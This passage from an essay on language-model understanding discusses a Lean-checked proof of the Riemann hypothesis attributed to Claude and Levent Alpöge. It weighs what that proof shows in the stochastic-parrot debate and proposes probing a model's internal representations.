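This is much stronger behavioural evidence than solving seating puzzles. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text. The result is further evidence against the behavioural prediction in Bender and Koller's octopus story, that a new enough problem will expose a system trained on form.

The computer check is especially relevant to the dispute over whether language models are "stochastic parrots". Readers may supply the coherence of a fluent biography or a persuasive essay, as Bender and colleagues argued, but Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, however generously a person might read it. Whatever produced the proof kept millions of lines consistent, or found and repaired the places where they weren't.

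Lean's check covers only the finished proof, so it doesn't show how Claude produced the steps. Claude might have compact internal representations of the mathematical objects, a huge collection of narrower techniques, or a mixture of the two. It might also keep much of what it needs in written notes and files, which a probe of its activations wouldn't detect.

A reliable checker can also turn an unreliable source of ideas into a reliable result. Suppose that one attempt at a difficult step has a 1% chance of success and that the checker rejects every failure. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

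1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Blind guessing could never produce a proof of this kind, so at least some of the attempts must have been good. But the finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, whether the failures were sensible mistakes or signs of confusion, or which contributions were Claude's and which were Alpöge's. In a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

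Formal mathematics is also more like Othello than like ordinary conversation, because its rules are explicit and a program can check whether a step is legal. Success there is strong evidence that a model can reason within such a system, but it doesn't test whether the model can track what each character in a story knows, or whether its words refer to anything outside the text. Someone who defines understanding as recovering a speaker's intent can accept the proof without changing their view.

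GPT-4's results on the seating puzzles show that a model can solve every problem in a set and still contradict itself about equivalent descriptions. Correct answers don't guarantee a coherent model of the situation, in mathematics or in puzzles. Researchers with access to Claude's activations could study how the two are connected by looking for its representation of a mathematical object during a proof, changing one property of that object, and checking whether the later steps change as the mathematics requires.
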